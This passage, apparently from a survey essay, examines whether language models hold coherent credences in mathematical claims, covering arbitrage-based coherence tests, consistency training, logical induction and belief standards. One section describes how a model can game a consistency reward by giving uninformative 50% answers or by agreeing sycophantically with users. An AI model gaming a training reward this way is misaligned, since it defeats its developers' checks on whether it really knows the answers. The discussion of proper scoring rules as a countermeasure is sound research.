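| From a standard theorem | If N is prime, then N divides 2ᴺ − 2 | A fault if the model can state and apply the theorem |
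| By calculation | Two different programs print the same digit for a given input | A fault only if the calculation fits the model's budget |
| By a proof that nobody has found | Two open conjectures that are in fact equivalent | No fault |

The second row needs careful elicitation, because the check is useless if the model rounds to whole percentages. A random 100-digit number N has about a 0.43% chance of being prime, and composite numbers of that size very rarely divide 2ᴺ − 2. A coherent model should therefore give the two claims almost the same small probability, with the divisibility claim slightly higher.

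### Mathematical claims in different words

*FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) comes close to a consistency check on mathematical claims. GPT-4o restated theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in up to eight ways, and nine models judged each statement true or false. All nine judged the original wording of 43 theorems correctly, but at least one equivalent rewording changed DeepSeek V3's answer on 5% of these theorems and Claude Haiku 4.5's on 42%.

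These changes were mostly not random. Thomas and Thomas asked most of the models each question eight times, and almost all the rewordings that caused Claude Haiku 4.5 to make an error did so consistently. Different models had trouble with different kinds of rewording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 17% of statements that reversed a comparison, such as writing 0 ≤ √x for √x ≥ 0, while GPT-4o made no errors on them. GPT-4o did worse than Claude when a definition replaced a term, such as "has exactly two positive divisors" for "prime".

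A model should assign the same credence to two wordings of one statement, at least when the definitions are familiar, because the relation between them is simple. Models that fail to do this may have recognized the usual wording of a theorem without being equally able to judge what it means. This matters for any test of credences on famous results or conjectures, where a model has probably seen one wording far more often than the others.

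The testers made logical mistakes too. People checked 15 rewordings of logical connectives and found that 7 changed the meaning, typically by turning "if" into "if and only if". Some models that seemed to contradict themselves had correctly rejected a false statement. Thomas and Thomas found such errors by looking for rewordings that most models got wrong, and excluded them from their main comparison. This method could also remove a valid question that most models got wrong because they shared a fault, so a person or a proof checker should confirm each exclusion.

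True-or-false answers are also a crude measure of credence. A drop from 51% to 49% reverses the answer, but a much larger drop from 99% to 60% does not. No published study seems to have run the full set of consistency checks on models' probabilities for mathematical claims.

### Why coherence is not accuracy

A forecaster who is certain of one false outcome can be perfectly coherent. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is sure that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. If the forecaster gives 100% to every event that includes this outcome and 0% to every other event, the linear program finds no profit. A bettor who knows something about stocks could win a lot of money from this forecaster, but the arbitrage measure counts only profits guaranteed in every logically possible outcome.

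The table applies the same idea to a distant digit of π that turns out to be a 3. Each forecaster gives a credence for each of the ten possible values.

| Forecaster's credences | Arbitrage profit per unit staked | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% for 7, and 0% for every other value | 0 | 0.2000 |
| 10% for every value | 0 | 0.0900 |
| 11% for every value | 0.01 | 0.0901 |

The third forecaster is incoherent because its credences add up to 110%, but its Brier score is less than half that of the first. Coherent credences can also be uninformative without being wrong. Li and colleagues point out that a model could pass every check in their test by giving one-third to each label and two-thirds to each negation for every item.

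Nevertheless, for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a lower (better) Brier score in every possible outcome. For example, changing credences of 50% and 60% in a claim and its negation to 45% and 55% improves the average score from 0.3050 to 0.3025 if the claim is true, and from 0.2050 to 0.2025 if it is false. This theorem comes from earlier work by Joel Predd and others, and Dragonevskiy extends it to the partial kinds of coherence that limited bettors can test.

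The guaranteed improvement is usually small. For Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model that Andrews and Sarkar tested, a profit of 0.199 implies that nearby coherent forecasts would have improved the average Brier score by at least 0.003. For GPT-OSS-120B, the guaranteed improvement is less than a millionth. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across the 15 models. Most of that correlation probably reflects general ability, since a model that understands a question better can improve on both measures. Removing a model's incoherence without improving its understanding may therefore not increase accuracy as much as the correlation suggests.

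## Training models to be coherent

If models' credences are incoherent, developers could try to train the incoherence away. How much they need to do depends on how coherent ordinary training already makes the models. A language model starts by learning to predict a huge amount of text, written by people who often disagree. *Are language models rational?* (2024) therefore questions whether such a model should have to be coherent at all. People have a reason to keep their beliefs consistent, because they are trying to describe a single world in which a claim and its negation can't both be true. Next-token training instead rewards a model for matching its text, even where the text contradicts itself.

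### Two authors and two styles

Dragonevskiy makes this doubt precise with an example. Two authors each write half of a collection of text. The first always asserts that a certain conjecture is true, and the second always asserts that it is false. The first writes formally 80% of the time, while the second writes informally 80% of the time. Suppose a model reads a formal passage that is about to state whether the conjecture is true. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first author wrote it is

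(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

A perfect predictor therefore gives "true" a probability of 80% after a formal passage and 20% after an informal one. In general, if authors use their favored styles with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the two credences differ by ρ, which is 0.6 here. A bettor can ask informally and pay 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the conjecture is true, then ask formally and sell an identical ticket for 80 cents. The payouts cancel whether or not the conjecture is true, so the bettor keeps 60 cents.

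More data or a larger network would not help, because the model already predicts the text as well as possible. Training would penalize a coherent answer, since giving 50% in both styles has an average log loss of 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the incoherent pair of 80% and 20%. Within either style, the model's credences are coherent, because they are a weighted average of two consistent authors' opinions. The credences conflict only between styles, and next-token training never compares them.

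One could object that the model has made no mistake, because style is evidence about who wrote a passage and a predictor that ignored it would do worse. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that the style of a user's question is not evidence about the conjecture, since the same user could have asked in the other style. The user wants the probability that the conjecture is true, but the model has learned how often passages in that style call it true.

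This reply is convincing for a model that people use as an adviser. But Dragonevskiy goes too far in concluding that only a training term that compares contexts can close the gap. If developers also train the model on questions with known answers, and ask them equally often in both styles, then style carries no information about the answer, so the best prediction is the same in both. Some evidence suggests that training on outcomes helps in this way. According to *Revealed Rationality*, Chandak and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts also made a model's forecasts more consistent, although the training did not target consistency.

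Disagreement among authors can also cause contradictions, even when their styles don't differ. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) imagines an encyclopedia by writers with conflicting beliefs, some of whom accept both sides of a contradiction. For *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (2022), Betz and Richardson trained small models on texts by simulated authors, each of whom was consistent. The models' credence in a statement roughly matched the share of authors who accepted it. Suppose three authors rank three objects in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two put A before B, two put B before C, and two put C before A, so a model that follows the majority on each statement ends up with an impossible circle. Betz and Richardson give a real example from the older model XLM-RoBERTa, which put Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw.

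This account explains contradictory verdicts better than it explains incoherent probabilities. A reasoner who thinks each author is equally likely to be right should have a credence of 2/3 in each of the three statements, so those credences are coherent. The contradiction appears only when someone turns them into yes-or-no answers.

### Traders limited to a few claims

Training against incoherence requires running a test many times, and a full coherence check is too slow for that. Dragonevskiy therefore uses the limited traders, who can combine at most k related claims. A set of 1,000 claims has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and a small linear program finds the best bets within each pair or triple.

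A higher k catches more errors, such as high credences in three statements when any two can be true together but all three cannot. Dragonevskiy describes the levels as a ladder and predicts that training at one level will generalize to new examples of the same patterns but not to patterns at the next level.

Limited coherence also has consequences for long proofs. If a conclusion follows from several premises, the doubt about it (100% minus the credence) should be no larger than the sum of the doubts about the premises. Suppose a proof starts from a claim with 99% credence and takes ten steps, each using the previous result and one new premise that also has 99% credence. The doubt about the final theorem should then be at most

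1% + 10 × 1% = 11%,

so its credence should be at least 89%. If the model breaks the rule by up to δ at each step, the limit on the doubt rises by 10δ. Dragonevskiy suggests that a trader could also use this bound to punish overconfidence in the conclusion. But the bound only limits how low the credence can be. A model can coherently be 100% sure of a theorem and less sure of one particular proof, because it may have other reasons to believe the theorem.

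These traders are much weaker than the ones in logical induction, who can trade any number of claims over many days and so exploit a reasoner that keeps pricing new theorems at 30 cents. Dragonevskiy's traders place one set of bets and need a guaranteed profit immediately. They can't exploit a model that gives every new theorem 30% and its negation 70%, so a model can pass this test without learning anything from proofs. The weaker test has the advantage of giving an exact result for a finite list of credences.

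### Training against a trader

Before training anything, Dragonevskiy measured the incoherence of four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on simple claims about capitals, mountains, rivers, ages and fictional objects. Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to end the project if every model's median guaranteed profit within a question format was below 0.05 per unit staked. The highest median was 0.024, which met the condition for ending the project. Dragonevskiy accepted the result for that measure but then looked for incoherence elsewhere.

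The models' credences were inconsistent mainly between question formats. When the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model assessed the same claims in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format, a trader exploiting the differences made an average profit of 0.15 per unit staked, which corresponds to credences about 30 percentage points apart. The profit was 0.02 for the 3-billion-parameter version and 0.06 for the 7-billion one, so it did not shrink steadily with size. On pairs formed by negating or rewording a claim, the largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capitals, but the trader's median profit against it was 0.43 for comparisons of mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a pair.

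Incoherence was low partly because of extreme confidence, which can be coherent even when it is wrong. The 7-billion-parameter model's credences were near 0% or 100% for almost every type of claim. Comparing formats also revealed faults in the test. In one run, an answer letter matched the first token of the Russian word for "true". This reversed the model's answers, so Dragonevskiy discarded the run.

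Dragonevskiy then trained the smallest Qwen model on facts with known answers and added a penalty equal to the profit of the best two-claim trader. The trader could bet on a claim and its negation, or on one claim in two formats. A second experiment added an anchor, a penalty of 0.5 × (p − t)² on claims used in the bets, where p is the model's credence and t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false. The table's last column gives accuracy on questions that require combining several comparisons.

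| Training | Runs | Median profit, negation | Mean profit, two formats | Accuracy, facts | Accuracy, chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% | 73% |
| Facts | 10 | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts and trader | 4 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts, trader and anchor | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |

The trader nearly eliminated negation errors even without the anchor, but two of the four runs lost their accuracy on chains of comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two forms of failure. In one, every credence settled near 50%. In the other, credences were extreme and agreed with one another but had little connection to the truth.

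With the anchor, eight of the ten runs met the preset standard for stability. The anchor may not be the only reason, because the second experiment also saved the best version of each model during training, using a score that included accuracy, and most of its runs used a weaker trader penalty. No run used the trader and this selection method without the anchor.

Training with the anchor but no trader cut the negation profit to 0.118, but the profit between formats was 0.137, no better than after training on facts alone. The improvement between formats therefore came from the trader.

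The prediction about levels held only in part. As Dragonevskiy expected, training on pairs of claims did not clearly improve coherence on conjunctions, which involve three claims. But it improved coherence on transitive comparisons, which also involve three, in all ten anchored runs.

At 7 billion parameters, the trader removed almost all of the negation profit and cut the profit between formats from 0.059 to 0.030, just short of the preset target of halving it. But one of the four runs fell to 51% accuracy on facts. Four later runs with different penalty weights avoided this collapse, though four runs are too few to establish a reliable recipe. On Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family, the method halved the profit between formats and greatly reduced errors on a wording of negation not used in training.

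One author ran all these experiments, using small models and sentences built from templates. The results show that a penalty can remove specific kinds of incoherence without necessarily reducing accuracy. The experiments did not include mathematical conjectures or long calculations, where it is much harder to recognize that two claims are related.

### Repairing forecasts without training

A program can also correct a model's forecasts after the model makes them. Paleka and colleagues built one called ArbitrageForecaster around GPT-4o mini. For each question, it generates a logically related question and prompts the model for both probabilities. It then finds the coherent pair of probabilities that an arbitrageur would use to bet against the model's, and outputs the one for the original question. For example, if the model gives 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation, ArbitrageForecaster outputs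 about 45% for the claim.

One repair does not guarantee consistency, because the program may use different related questions the next time. Suppose the model gives 50% to a claim, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program combines the first two and answers 55% for the claim. When asked about the first paraphrase, it combines the last two and answers 65%. Paleka and colleagues therefore also applied the repair to its own outputs, up to four times. If each repair uses a pair of questions, every extra round doubles the number of forecasts, so four rounds can take 16 forecasts per answer.

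ArbitrageForecaster became more consistent on the checks it applied, and more rounds helped further. The gains were largest for negation, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for the expected-evidence check. But it did not reliably improve on other checks or make more accurate forecasts. The experiments were small, and Paleka and colleagues call them preliminary.

The lack of improvement in accuracy does not contradict the theorem that some coherent set of credences always has a better Brier score. The theorem is about the average score over the whole set, but ArbitrageForecaster reports only one forecast from it. If the claim in the first example is true, lowering its probability from 50% to 45% worsens the score on that question from 0.25 to about 0.30. The score on the negation improves by more, but ArbitrageForecaster does not report that forecast.

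Dragonevskiy tested a similar correction on the untrained model's answers to 206 pairs of factual claims. The correction raised accuracy on negation pairs from 53% to 61%, but forcing two wordings of the same claim to agree lowered accuracy from 50% to 47%. For example, if the model gives a true claim 70% in one wording and 10% in another, changing both to 40% improves the average Brier score from 0.45 to 0.36. But if a credence above 50% counts as "yes", the model goes from one correct answer to none.

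### Other consistency training

A model can also become more coherent by being trained on text it wrote. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained small models from scratch on an artificial language that could only state the order of two objects. The models' credences were inconsistent even though the training texts were internally consistent. For example, swapping the two statements that came before a third could change a model's credence in the third. Betz and Richardson then had each model write texts starting from its strongest beliefs, and trained it on these texts mixed with some of the original ones. After 300 rounds, the order of the statements mattered less and the credences fit the multiplication rule for probabilities better. Credences in a statement and its negation had added up to about 100% from the start.

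Self-training also reduced violations of transitivity, which had affected over 15% of the tests in some models. This is weaker evidence of coherence, because the test required

P(A before C) ≥ P(A before B) × P(B before C),

which is not a law of probability, as Betz and Richardson acknowledge. In the earlier example with three authors, the two probabilities on the right are both 2/3, which gives a product of 4/9. The probability on the left is only 1/3. The credences are coherent but still fail the test.

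Self-training also helped when the researchers taught the models a statement that contradicted their earlier beliefs. Self-trained models could adjust their other credences and remain about as coherent as before, while models without self-training learned the statement but became much less coherent. Whether this would hold for a large model trained on ordinary language is an open question.

Some training methods compare a model's stated probabilities with its own behavior. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. They told it the probability for half of the coins. For the others, the model could imitate the flips but could not reliably state the probability. They then rewarded the model on 40 of these coins when its stated probability predicted its own flips well. On the remaining ten, which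 they held out of this training, the R² between stated probabilities and the model's flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. On the 40 training coins, stated probabilities also moved much closer to the true ones, because the model had already learned to generate realistic flips. If its flips had been far from the true probabilities, the same reward would have taught it to state the wrong probabilities.

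*Revealed Rationality* describes two other successes. Kim and colleagues reduced the drift in a model's repeated answers by training it to be consistent with itself. Qiu and colleagues improved models' probabilistic reasoning by training them on the predictions of a Bayesian model, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. Methods that target calibration, however, may not reduce incoherence. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* reports that common ways of reducing calibration error did not reduce violations of the probability axioms. Training on human feedback and chain-of-thought reasoning made confidence estimates more useful but did not make them coherent either.

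*Revealed Rationality* proposes using the linear program for finding Dutch books as a training penalty. Developers would ask about many related events in varied wording and keep the model in one role, such as a weather forecaster. Andrews and Sarkar suggest a similar reward for whole sets of forecasts. GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it saw all the events together, so training might teach it to consider related events before answering about one. Neither paper trains a model to test its proposal.

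### Gaming a consistency reward

A model can earn a perfect consistency score without knowing anything. Let a be its credence in a claim and b its credence in the negation. A trader's profit per unit staked is

|a + b − 1| / 2,

which is zero whenever the two credences add up to 100%. Suppose 80% of the claims of some kind are true, and the model can't tell which. The table compares four ways to avoid the penalty.

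| Credence in every claim | Credence in every negation | Trader's profit | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.80 | Infinite |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.20 | Infinite |
| 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

The trader's penalty is the same in all four cases, so it does not favor the last one. The Brier score and log loss do, because both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a reasoner gets the best expected score by reporting its actual credence. Adding either one to the training objective, for claims with known answers, penalizes both uninformative answers of 50% and confident errors. Rewarding only correct yes-or-no answers would not be enough, because a model that answers "yes" gets the same reward whether its credence is 51% or 100%.

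Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, likewise recommend keeping an ordinary training objective alongside any reward for consistency. Otherwise a model might avoid contradictions by becoming so cautious that its answers are useless. They also cite work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, or inclined to agree with the user. If a model answers a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another, giving the wrong answer to both earns the same consistency reward as giving the right answer to both.

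More varied checks are harder to game. For example, the conditional-probability check catches a model that always answers 50%. Paleka and colleagues suggest training a second system to look for checks that the model will fail. Dragonevskiy tried a simple version, in which a small network divided its bets between real opportunities and decoys made of logically unrelated claims. The share of its budget on real opportunities rose from about half to 75%, and training the language model against this network made it about as coherent as training it against the exact trader.

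Credences in open conjectures are especially hard to protect from gaming because nobody can score them yet. If a model can tell which conjectures are settled, it could give calibrated answers to those and 50% to the rest. Developers could make this harder by training on conjectures that mathematicians settled after the model's original training data ended, without telling the model which ones they were. The model would then have to treat them like open conjectures, but the developers could score its answers.

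## Whether language models answer the problem of logical omniscience

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution to the problem of logical omniscience. It is therefore unclear whether a language model would solve the problem, even if developers trained it until its credences in mathematical claims were accurate and almost perfectly coherent.

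An answer to the problem of logical omniscience could be a norm, a procedure or a description. A norm defines which credences are rational for a reasoner with limited computing power. A procedure produces good credences with a feasible amount of computation. A description explains how actual reasoners cope with not knowing everything that follows from their beliefs. For a distant digit of π, a norm would justify a credence of 10% in each possible value, a procedure would output those credences within seconds, and a description would explain why a mathematician answers 10% without calculating anything.

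### Norms for a limited reasoner

A language model does not supply a norm. If a model assigns a probability of 30% to the claim that a distant digit is a 7, that is a fact about the model, and calling it a mistake requires a separate standard. A model could write an essay defending some norm, but readers would have to judge the essay's arguments, and the model's own credences would not strengthen them.

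Logical induction is mainly an answer of this kind. Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells had called for a weaker version of the rule against Dutch books, and Garrabrant and colleagues provided one by limiting the bettors. They designed logical inductors to meet only two requirements, that a computer can run the method and that nobody can exploit it in practice, and proved that ten other requirements on their list follow. They still call the result a partial solution, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it as one answer among other possible ones. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a norm for choices. Roughly, an agent should keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to earn high rewards, and follow the ones that yield the rewards they predict.

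Both norms concern what happens over an endless series of days or decisions, so they are hard to apply to a finite set of answers from a model. A norm that a model can satisfy to different degrees would be easier to use. The philosopher Julia Staffel, partly in work with Glauber De Bona, has argued that people who can't be perfectly coherent still benefit from being closer to coherence, as long as they approach it in the right way.

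This approach has trouble with logical claims. Suppose the distant digit is a 3, and perfect coherence requires respecting every fact of arithmetic. The only perfectly coherent credences are then 100% for 3 and 0% for the other nine values. The arbitrage measure equals the largest change that any single credence needs, so giving every value 10% is 90 points from perfect coherence, while giving every value 50% is only 50 points away. The measure therefore rates the worse answer as more coherent. Averaging the squared changes would rate 10% as more coherent, but that average is the Brier score, so incoherence would be the same as inaccuracy.

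A graded norm for limited reasoners therefore has to leave out some logical relations. Dragonevskiy does this by limiting traders to k claims. If no such trader can guarantee a profit above ε, the model counts as understanding the relevant vocabulary to degree (k, ε). Dragonevskiy argues that people and machines can understand only by degrees, because full coherence is too hard to check. But measuring a model's behavior cannot settle which relations a reasoner ought to notice, so somebody still has to decide that.

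Dragonevskiy also considers letting a model state a range of credences, following the statistician Peter Walley. Suppose a model gives 20–60% to a conjecture and 50–70% to its negation. These ranges are coherent because they contain a pair of credences that add up to 100%, such as 40% and 60%. A wide range would show that the model has little basis for an opinion. A single credence of 50% would not show this, because the model should also give 50% to a random-looking bit when it knows well that such bits are 1 half the time.

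### What counts as a credence

Norms for credences apply only to something that has credences. In *Are language models rational?*, the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and three computer scientists distinguish people who violate the norms of rationality from a toaster, to which the norms don't apply. They assume for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, but point out that representing something is not the same as believing it. For example, someone who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant makes a mistake by believing they are, but not by imagining it.

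Hofweber and his coauthors argue that a network trained only to predict text has no beliefs, because its internal states only have to help predict the text, and they can do that while representing the world falsely. Further training can change this if it rewards truthful answers. They acknowledge the possible objection that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be false. Mathematics partly avoids this problem because a proof checker's verdict does not depend on anyone's opinion. But rewarding valid proofs does not directly train a model to state 80% confidence instead of 95% in a conjecture it can't prove.

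Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the network. They argue that the usual ways of getting honest credences from people, such as bets, don't work on a model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. They propose four requirements, each of which a network can meet to some degree:

- Accuracy: the internal state should track the truth on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
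- Coherence: it should roughly obey the laws of logic and probability, and stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.
- Uniformity: the same method should find it in different subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on it when producing its output.

No single requirement is enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a method that found a state that distinguished true sentences from false ones more than 80% of the time. When they added sentences with "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The method had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not truth itself. To test whether a model uses a state, researchers can alter it and check whether the model's answers change accordingly. In mathematics, they could raise a model's internal confidence in a lemma and see whether the model spends more effort on proofs that rely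 on it.

The accuracy requirement fits logical uncertainty poorly. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, but chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains a model's success. Yet a 10% credence in a true claim about a distant digit is reasonable, even though it is far from accurate for that one claim. As a remedy, they suggest in a footnote testing calibration on claims nobody could know, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars. Digits that the tester can compute but the model cannot would make a better test, because the tester can score the answers.

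A simpler standard uses only the model's outputs. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a view close to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's, on which a model believes a claim if, when asked directly, it consistently asserts the claim or says things that fit with it. By this standard, a model that accepts a theorem in one wording and rejects it in another has no settled belief about it. Both standards allow for credences in language models but make having them a matter of degree, which may differ between simple arithmetic and open conjectures.

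### A model and a logical inductor, part by part

| Part | Logical inductor | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | One credence per claim each day, the same for every trader | A credence that can change with the prompt and the elicitation method |
| Traders | Eventually, every efficient betting strategy | Usually none, because training scores answers separately |
| Source of proved facts | A deductive process that eventually lists every theorem | Text, and the problems and proofs that developers choose for training |
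| Budget | Grows without limit, but nobody can direct it to a question | Limited, but a user can spend it on one question |
| Correction over time | Traders push against any error they can exploit | Retraining, or new text in the current conversation |

A learned feature may be the closest thing to a trader in a language model. Richard Ngo compares traders to scientific theories in *Towards a formal scientific epistemology*. A trader can specialize in one subject and gain influence by predicting new results. A feature that detects even numbers could work similarly, by lowering the network's credence that a number is prime. Training strengthens such features when they improve predictions.

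A reader of Ngo's post objected that wealth means less in a logical inductor than this comparison suggests. The algorithm can set the traders' starting budgets almost arbitrarily, and it has to run every trader on its list each day, even those that have done badly. A network is more selective in this respect, since training can weaken a useless feature until it has no effect.

The analogy is weaker for traders who bet only on how two prices are related. Ordinary training has no equivalent of these traders because, as Pres and colleagues observe, it evaluates each output on its own, and many faults appear only when someone compares answers. In *Yeonwoo Kim's Shortform*, Kim makes one of the few direct comparisons between the two approaches, likening a logical inductor to an army that employs auditors to catch soldiers who break formation. AI companies, Kim says, prefer to use their computing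 power for more soldiers. Developers can add checks across answers, as Dragonevskiy did by training a small model against a trader, but that trader could combine only two claims.

### Machine-checked proofs as a deductive process

Training a language model on machine-checked proofs resembles a deductive process. A search keeps supplying new proofs, and the model learns from them in each round of retraining, much as a logical inductor learns from the latest theorems each day.

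The resemblance is incomplete because the payouts are defined differently. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh explain in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) that if a market paid only when someone proved a sentence, its prices would reflect whether the sentence is provable, which can differ from whether it is true. If the axioms settle neither a sentence nor its negation, a bet on either would never pay, so both bets should be nearly worthless. A logical inductor avoids this by valuing shares under every assignment of true and false to sentences that the proofs so far allow. Each assignment makes exactly one of the two sentences true, so their prices should add up to about $1.

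A network that learns to predict whether a search will succeed has the same limitation as the simpler market. The probabilities it assigns to finding a proof and to finding a refutation may add up to far less than 100%, so they can't serve as credences in the conjecture and its negation.

A new theorem also affects a logical inductor's other prices more directly than it affects a language model's other credences. Once the deductive process proves "φ or ψ", a trader can profit if the prices of φ and ψ still add up to less than $1. Training a network on the same proof makes it more likely to produce similar proofs, but the usual training objective doesn't require its credences in φ and ψ to add up to at least 100%.

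Developers also decide which problems the network is trained on. The deductive process eventually reaches every theorem, including uninteresting ones and those with enormous proofs, but a training set made from contest problems and successful proof searches contains mostly claims with fairly short proofs. A network could be well calibrated on such claims and still be badly wrong about conjectures that no one has managed to settle.

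### The case for a practical answer

A language model can give a credence in seconds, whereas the logical induction algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Unlike the algorithm, a model can also focus on the conjecture a user cares about or select which lemma to try next.

Copying a logical inductor into a network would be harder than copying some other ideal reasoners. *LLM in context learning as approximating Solomonoff* describes how Google DeepMind trained a transformer to approximate Solomonoff induction, using data generated by running random programs for a limited time. Nobody knows a comparably easy way to generate a logical inductor's probabilities. Developers don't need these probabilities, though, because a network trained with log loss on settled claims learns sensible credences from the outcomes alone.

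Even a rough credence is more informative than a failed search for a proof. *Math for AI safety* discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate in return. If the proof is one step longer than FairBot's search limit, FairBot doesn't cooperate, just as it wouldn't if the other program were certain to defect. A program that could assign 95% credence to cooperation could treat these two cases differently.

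Credences can also guide a search without being well calibrated. Suppose a prover has two independent ways to prove a lemma. A calculation takes 1 minute and works with probability 20%, and a longer argument takes 10 minutes and works with probability 60%. The average time until the prover succeeds or runs out of options is

1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 minutes if it starts with the calculation, and

10 + 0.4 × 1 = 10.4 minutes if it starts with the longer argument.

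The prover should start with whichever option has the higher chance of success per minute. A model that wrongly halved both probabilities would still put the calculation first. A proof checker also limits the harm from bad estimates, which can waste the prover's time but can't get an invalid proof accepted.

Deciding whether to search for a proof at all requires calibrated forecasts. If a proof is worth $100 and an attempt costs $20, the attempt pays off on average only if its chance of success is above 20%. In the test on geometric analysis, the model forecast an average chance of success of about 62% but resolved only about 10% of the conjectures. An attempt would therefore gain $42 on average according to the forecasts, but lose $10 on average at the actual success rate. Language models are already practical for ordering a search, but they are much less dependable for deciding how much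 to stake on a single conjecture.

### The case for mere imitation

Critics can reply that a model only reproduces how people talk about mathematics. Herrmann and Levinstein quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who wrote that a basic language model "doesn't 'really' know anything" because all it does is predict sequences. They answer that Shanahan confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people track the truth about many things because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. A network may likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

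Their answer shows that prediction and knowledge are compatible, but it doesn't show that a model tracks the truth about any particular conjecture. Text is a biased record even of simple facts. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom write that a banana is yellow. Mathematical writing is also biased, because mathematicians publish proofs more often than failed attempts and rarely attach a number to phrases such as "widely believed".

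A person who knows no number theory can sensibly adopt the experts' confidence in a conjecture, provided that the experts' record justifies it. But a language model could copy their tone without checking their record. Among well-known conjectures that have been settled, about a fifth to a quarter turned out to be false, so a model that turns every "widely believed" into 99% will be overconfident. A model that relies on imitation also has no expert opinion to copy when it faces a new conjecture.

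The dependence on wording is stronger evidence of imitation, because rewording a question doesn't change the mathematics. Dragonevskiy's example of two authors with different styles shows how next-token training can produce this fault even in a perfect predictor. But the fault doesn't prove that a model has no mathematical judgment. A model can correctly infer that a number isn't prime because it is even, and still give inconsistent answers about a conjecture. Some of its credences may come from calculation, others from patterns in similar claims or from copied opinion, and we can't tell which from a single percentage.

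### Comparison with human mathematicians

Even if language models only imitate mathematicians, they might still describe how mathematicians cope with logical uncertainty. George Pólya was among the first to study how mathematicians judge plausibility before they have a proof. One possible explanation is amortized inference, in which a mathematician's hunch about a conjecture draws on experience with similar ones. In Gershman and Goodman's experiments, people reused their answers to earlier questions, which supports the general idea.

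To describe how people reason, however, a language model has to match their mistakes too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes rejected a true inequality because it was written the other way around, which a mathematician would be very unlikely to do. Models also learn largely from finished text, which leaves out most of the drawings, conversations and abandoned attempts through which mathematicians form their opinions. Amortized inference therefore describes how a trained network copes with logical uncertainty better than it describes how a mathematician does.

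It also seems unfair to require a guarantee from a model when we let human mathematicians hold credences without one. When Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, but they had no rule for how much. Herrmann and Levinstein likewise note that people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent, yet are coherent enough for theories of belief to be useful.

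This defense answers the demand for a guarantee. The theorems about logical inductors don't give a date by which all their credences become reliable, so even a logical inductor would offer no guarantee to someone who needs a credence today. But mathematicians have other safeguards that a model may lack. If a mathematician gives a conjecture 80% in the morning and 50% in the afternoon, she or her colleagues can notice the conflict. Mathematicians also usually remember a result the day after reading its proof, whereas a model with frozen weights can carry a result from one conversation to the next only if its developers save the earlier text and include it in later prompts.

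Inconsistency is more costly in a model than in a person because a model runs in many copies. If rewording a question changes a credence by 10 points, a bettor can make 10 cents on a $1 bet by trading on the difference. A mathematician would probably notice after a few trades, but a model could offer the same two prices in a million pairs of separate conversations and lose $100,000. Copies of one model share nearly all their mistakes, though mathematicians can share mistakes too, as they did about the unit distance conjecture.

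The defense also does not show that mathematicians' credences are good enough to serve as a standard. Mathematicians rarely put numbers on their credences, so nobody has a large record of how well calibrated those credences are. A model's record would be much easier to build, since a tester could ask it about hundreds of open conjectures in an afternoon.
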